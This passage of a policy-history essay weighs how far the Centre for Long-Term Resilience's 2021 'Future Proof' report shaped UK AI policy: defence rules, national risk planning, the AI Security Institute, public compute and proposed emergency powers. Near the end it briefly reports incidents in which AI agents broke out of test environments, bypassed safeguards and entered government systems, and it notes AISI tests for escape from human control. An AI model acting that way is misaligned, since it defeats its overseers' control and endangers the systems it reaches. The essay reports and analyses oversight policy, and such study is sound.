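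Ord and colleagues had suggested that the new authority should regulate military AI through a Joint Service Publication, and in November 2024 the ministry issued one, called *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. Ministers had said that it would set out who was accountable for AI, what processes they had to follow and how they had to report. The ministry uses Joint Service Publications for most of its internal rules, so the shared format is weak evidence that the proposal influenced it. The ministry also did not create the specialist regulator that CLTR had wanted to enforce the rules.

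### What CLTR said it had contributed

CLTR's strongest claim to influence over defence policy concerns ministers' promise in the defence AI strategy to consider "extreme and even existential risks which may arise" from AI. Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues wrote in *The UK Defence AI Strategy*, published a week after the strategy itself, that this was among the commitments that reflected their recommendations. They said they had commented on parts of earlier drafts and had been working with the ministry on ways to reduce the risks of military AI.

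The timing, wording and testimony all suggest outside influence on the ministry's policy. Defence ministries seldom write about existential risk, and "extreme" was CLTR's preferred term. The people who testified had an interest in claiming influence, but their claim was specific and ministry officials could easily have contradicted it. Together, this is the best evidence of influence on any policy discussed so far. However, the credit belongs to researchers who commented on drafts in 2022, and the evidence does not show that anyone at the ministry had used the 2021 report. The phrase also committed the ministry to very little.

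Whittlestone and colleagues still found a good deal missing. They mainly objected to the ministry's plan to apply its existing safety rules to AI, because they thought those rules would often be inadequate for modern systems. A simple statistical model that stays fixed after training is much easier to check than a system that keeps learning in service, and they asked how the ministry would choose between them. They also asked when it would decide that the risks of using AI outweighed the benefits, and suggested setting some red lines in advance. They worried that pressure to deploy AI "at pace" would leave too little time to develop new tests for it. They recommended hiring specialists in AI safety and ethics, separating the people who manage risks from those who oversee and audit them, and setting up an advisory panel on extreme risks.

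They did not mention nuclear weapons or the definition of autonomous weapons, although CLTR had asked for changes to both a year earlier. They may have thought they had lost those arguments, or preferred to press for changes that officials might accept. By February 2024 the UK Government was assessing how its existing safety rules "may need to evolve" for AI, which was close to what they had asked for. However, the ministry could have reached the same conclusion from two years of trying to use AI.

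### AI in national risk planning

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience was also still pressing for changes to how the government handled risk in general, and on 7 February 2022 it published a joint paper by Ord, Mercer and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Cambridge centre. They wanted the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) to look "well beyond two years", because a slowly developing danger could otherwise go unassessed until it was almost too late to prepare. They again asked for a single official responsible for risk management across government, "akin to" a Chief Risk Officer, who would not need to be an expert on each risk. On AI they asked only for better monitoring and more technical expertise, and left out the defence requests.

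The paper also quoted Penny Mordaunt, who was a Cabinet Office minister in 2021. She had said that year that the government needed to follow the work of organisations like Ord's institute in Oxford, one of the groups behind "Future Proof", to understand "the prospects of humanity against AI" and other dangers. Her remark shows that at least one minister knew of the researchers and valued their work, whereas the public record does not show this for the National AI Strategy. It does not show that she had read the report or changed a policy because of it.

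The government partly met the request for a longer horizon. Officials now assess accidents and natural hazards over five years but still assess deliberate attacks over two, so the deliberate misuse of AI would fall under the shorter period. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) probably did not cause this change. Ministers had announced a review of the NSRA before "Future Proof" came out, and the Royal Academy of Engineering examined its methods for them. A Lords committee on risk planning had also criticised the assessment for neglecting longer-term risks, as the CLTR paper itself pointed out.

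The public National Risk Register of August 2023 listed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-running problem that gradually weakens the country, rather than an acute risk, for which officials describe a worst-case scenario and estimate its likelihood. The register mentioned misinformation and lost economic competitiveness, which are much less severe than the catastrophes that concerned CLTR. ChatGPT had been released eight months earlier, so officials would probably have included AI even without the 2021 report.

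Like CLTR, the same Lords committee had called for a Chief Risk Officer. In the Resilience Framework of December 2022, ministers instead created a Head of Resilience to issue guidance and encourage good practice. The Resilience Action Plan of July 2025 left each major risk with a lead department and did not create a post with the power to hold ministers to account, which CLTR had considered essential.

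## Frontier AI work in the science and technology department, 2023 to 2026

The Office for AI joined the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. Ministers had made little visible progress on Actions 9 and 10 of their AI strategy, but in April they announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce to build British capability in large models as well as study safety. In June they appointed Ian Hogarth as its chair. He was a technology investor who had just published an essay warning against a race to "God-like AI", and he focused the taskforce mostly on safety. By September it had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce.

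Rishi Sunak hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Several leading developers agreed to let governments test models before release. Sunak made the Frontier AI Taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute (AISI). In February 2025 Labour ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security, not bias or freedom of speech.

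In July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, merged DSIT with the business department, as Civil Service World reported in *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). Peers immediately pressed ministers about AI funding and strategy, according to Saran's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (2026). AISI survived the merger, although at the end of November its website still described it as part of DSIT.

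### Testing and technical staff

CLTR had asked for £600,000 a year to monitor progress in AI. AISI puts its budget at £66 million a year, 110 times that amount and nearly 29 times the total cost of the proposals CLTR priced in its AI chapter. AISI staff test whether frontier models can help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, how easily users can bypass a model's safeguards, and whether a model might escape human control. By the end of 2025 they had tested more than thirty models and begun publishing a report on the trends.

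AISI shares CLTR's aim of a government that can anticipate risks, but its method is different. Its most important work is examining companies' models before the public can use them, which "Future Proof" never proposed.

The request for technical staff went unmet for two years. Hogarth wrote in the taskforce's first progress report that DSIT had employed only one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that by October 2026 AISI had "over a hundred exceptional technical experts". CLTR's £1.5 million a year could hardly have paid for a fifth of them. But CLTR had wanted specialists spread across departments to check the systems each one was buying, whereas ministers put theirs in one building. A researcher who tests a chatbot for knowledge of pathogens is not much help to a Home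 Office official choosing software for the police.

### Public compute and alignment grants

Spending on compute has also gone far beyond the £35 million annual fund that CLTR requested. An official review of the country's computing needs reported in March 2023, and ministers promised about £900 million, mostly for an exascale supercomputer, a machine capable of a billion billion calculations a second. They also set up the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded machines. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and opened fully in July 2025. It cost £225 million, compared with £175 million for five years of CLTR's proposed fund.

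In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of its predecessor's computing plans, including the exascale supercomputer intended for Edinburgh. Ten months later it promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer there.

Belfield had wanted the fund to serve safety research and other socially useful work. Researchers in British universities, public bodies and smaller companies can apply for free time on the AI Research Resource, and AISI has priority access. Alignment researchers can therefore get compute, but they compete with other applicants for it, and ministers have justified the spending mainly by economic growth and scientific leadership. A similar fund was also under study in Washington before CLTR proposed one. The spending is therefore weaker evidence of CLTR's influence than its size might suggest.

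Government funding for alignment research matches the report's recommendations more closely. "Future Proof" suggested several ways to fund technical safety research, including through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a new public body for funding ambitious science. ARIA later committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that looks for mathematical guarantees that an AI system will behave safely. In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, which had £15 million for grants and backers including Anthropic and Amazon. "Future Proof" gave no figure, so there is no way to tell whether ministers met its request in full.

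### The people who moved

All three contributors to the AI chapter stayed close to government, and two worked in it. Jade Leung left OpenAI for the taskforce in 2023, became AISI's chief technology officer, and in 2025 also became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. Markus Anderljung, who works at the Oxford centre GovAI, was seconded to the Cabinet Office as a senior policy specialist. Jess Whittlestone is head of AI policy at CLTR, according to her GovAI profile.

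Leung's career is the best evidence that the network behind "Future Proof" shaped DSIT's work, but it does little to show that the report itself did. Ministers had created and funded the taskforce before she joined, and as a governance specialist from OpenAI she would have been an obvious recruit even if she had not helped to write a chapter of the report.

The profile also lists two papers from 2023 that matter more here than the report. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, published in May, argued that developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities and for the models' tendency to use them harmfully. *Frontier AI Regulation* followed in July and proposed safety standards for the most capable models. Whittlestone, Leung and Anderljung co-wrote both with many others. Together, the papers describe much of what AISI was set up to do. Within about two months of the second paper,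 the government changed "Foundation Model" in the taskforce's name to "Frontier AI". Leading AI companies had also begun using the word "frontier" that summer, so the new name does not show whether the papers influenced the government. But they are a better place to look for the intellectual origin of AISI's testing than "Future Proof", which lacked the idea behind it.

Matthew Clifford, who had interviewed the report's authors for his podcast in June 2021, also became influential. He chaired ARIA, and in 2023 he was one of Sunak's two representatives for the Bletchley summit, negotiating with governments and companies over what they would sign. Under Labour he wrote the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, published in January 2025, whose fifty recommendations included expanding the AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030 and continuing to support AISI. He plainly knew CLTR's arguments,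 but his plan is about growth and the interview had dwelt on biosecurity, so there is little reason to attribute the plan's computing targets to that conversation.

CLTR also continued to give advice. In August 2023 it published a briefing, *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, with the Alan Turing Institute's security centre, written with the summit in mind. Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) considered what government could do at three stages of an AI system's life: design and training, first deployment, and long-term spread through society. They recommended impact assessments before deployment and monitoring afterwards, particularly for frontier AI. They also wanted officials to collect and analyse incident reports and to explore licensing, registration and liability for developers. They called for "red lines" against using autonomous agents in critical infrastructure, and said humans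 had to control the nuclear deterrent. This was a large change from 2021, when CLTR had asked almost nothing of private companies. At Bletchley, ministers secured voluntary testing from the companies but did not take up licensing.

### Other explanations for 2023

The release of ChatGPT explains the timing of the UK's AI summit better than anything CLTR did. Policymakers were "in a state of panic" when Sunak announced the summit in June 2023, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). Hundreds of scientists and executives had just signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. CLTR had been making a similar case to ministers for two years, which had led to a few paragraphs in a government strategy.

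The companies had better access than any think tank. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together that May. According to the New Statesman (2026), Demis Hassabis of DeepMind briefed him on whether AI was an existential threat, though Hassabis later described AI to Keir Starmer's cabinet as a solution for government. Lobbying by companies partly overlapped with CLTR's influence, however. Leung was working for OpenAI when she contributed to "Future Proof", and the acknowledgements thank Jack Clark of Anthropic. Employees of the leading companies also helped to write the paper on testing for extreme risks. An official could have heard the same proposal from a think tank and a company, and both might have got it from the same source.

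Sunak's own interest also mattered, because a department's suggestion alone would not have led a prime minister to give two days and a great deal of diplomatic effort to the subject. The Institute for Government thought the energy behind the summit suggested a leader "with one eye on his legacy". His interest explains why Britain held the summit better than it explains why Britain went on to hire people who could test models.

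The most serious rival to CLTR as an influence on the institutions is *A New National Purpose*, which the former party leaders Tony Blair and William Hague published on 13 June 2023. It proposed a national laboratory called Sentinel to research and test safe AI, which would eventually serve as the "brain" for a British and an international regulator. It also recommended that the taskforce report directly to the Prime Minister and that the planned growth in public compute be ten times larger. Heavier users of that compute would have to show that they were using it responsibly.

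| Subject | Ord and colleagues, 2021 | Blair and Hague, 2023 | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and testing | Metrics and forecasting, £600,000 a year | A national laboratory to test and research safe AI | AISI, at about £66 million a year |
| Technical staff | Fellowships and posts across departments, £1.5 million a year | Advice from a new generation of researchers; a joint AI team for No 10 and DSIT | More than a hundred experts, all in AISI |
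| Compute | About £35 million a year, for safety and social benefit | Ten times the planned increase, with duties for heavy users | £225 million for Isambard-AI, among other machines, open to many fields |
| Safety research | More money, no figure | Research inside the laboratory | £15 million through AISI and £59 million through ARIA |

AISI looks much more like Sentinel than like anything in "Future Proof", although it has no link to a regulator. Blair and Hague cannot have caused the taskforce or the summit, because ministers had announced the taskforce seven weeks before their paper came out and Sunak had announced the summit a few days before. They may have helped to decide what the taskforce became. They also complained that recent AI strategies, including the government's, made "little to no mention" of AGI or large language models. Their complaint suggests that CLTR's earlier success,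 the few paragraphs on AGI in the 2021 strategy, had left little impression.

### The complaint about effective altruism

Critics say that a small group of philosophers and researchers, funded by a few rich donors, persuaded governments to worry about imaginary machines when real ones were already doing harm. POLITICO's *Archives for Laurie Clarke* lists a 2023 article headlined "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans". spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) said that effective altruists had put some $500 million behind the policy "obsession with AI". It named Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried as donors, and said that such money had bought respectability through bodies like Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord then worked.

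CLTR lists effective altruism among the sources of its ideas, and EA Funds gave it $100,000 in 2021. That grant is one five-thousandth of the figure in spiked, which covers far more than one country or one think tank. Such funding pays for people to be available when a minister suddenly wants advice, which in 2023 was a considerable advantage over academics with teaching to do, but it does not explain why ministers wanted the advice.

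The German campaign group AlgorithmWatch makes a more careful version of the criticism. Its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts that long-term risks deserve attention but objects to treating AGI as the only one. It argues that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions and politics. The overlap between CLTR's contributors and the AI companies gives this argument some support.

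CLTR's own work is the best reply to this criticism. In 2023, Janjeva and colleagues complained that present-day harms remained "largely unaddressed", wanted ministers to consult communities already hurt by automation, and warned that the loudest voices, often in industry, might shape policy to suit their own interests. AlgorithmWatch makes a similar argument. A year later, in *AI incident reporting*, CLTR's Tommy Shaffer Shane asked DSIT to start collecting reports of AI failures, and his examples included wrongly stopped benefits and unfair exam marks as well as misaligned agents. Ministers, not CLTR, removed bias from AISI's remit in 2025, citing national security.

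The word "speculative" is also harder to defend now. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* described recent incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments, bypassed safeguards and got into government systems. Nobody died, and the incidents don't prove that AI will cause a catastrophe, but a government that had ignored loss of control until 2026 would now look careless.

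### Where CLTR and ministers differ

Labour came to power in 2024 promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, but it has still not passed an AI bill. In late September 2025, CLTR published 34 proposals for the long-overdue bill, nearly all of them about emergencies. In *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, quoted by Nathan Gevao, CLTR argued that the British government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" and that the companies' voluntary commitments were "imperfect and fragile". It wanted the law to require companies to report serious incidents. It also wanted officials to be able, in a crisis, to demand information from a company, direct its actions and, if necessary, restrict access to its models. Its other proposals included regular exercises with the leading companies and a national AI security strategy. CLTR took its framework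 from the government's approach to biological security.

This was in some ways a retreat. Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told TIME that emergency planning meant accepting "more dangerous models more widely deployed than you would ideally want". In 2023 CLTR had hoped to govern how companies developed such models. By 2025 it was planning for when one of them went wrong, partly because American hostility to the European Union's AI Act had made regulating the models look very unattractive.

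Ministers have since moved some way towards it. On 12 October 2026 Narayan, who now attends cabinet, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office's announcement that day, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), said that ministers would look at reporting of serious incidents and near misses through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Officials were also working out how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents, which might unfold faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the government then tabled a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

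By the time of the announcement, CLTR had been asking for incident reporting for just over three years. Shaffer Shane had himself pointed out that the American and Chinese governments, the EU and a broad range of experts also favoured it. The announcement also came a few months after the kind of incident that tends to prompt governments to make such promises.

The MPs thought the promises fell well short. Five weeks later, they reported that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI and that AISI depended on voluntary cooperation, so it had no guarantee of seeing a model before release or being told about an accident. They identified ten gaps, including compulsory incident reporting and a power to halt deployment, both of which were on CLTR's list.

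Ministers seem to disagree about how to fill these gaps. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found that in October the government was struggling to decide how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover. On 7 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that an AI law was "not something any one country could pass" and might cut Britain off from the newest models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*. His objection is weaker against CLTR's proposals than against a licensing system, because emergency powers would go unused until something went badly wrong, though they might still worry a company deciding whether to release its next model in Britain.
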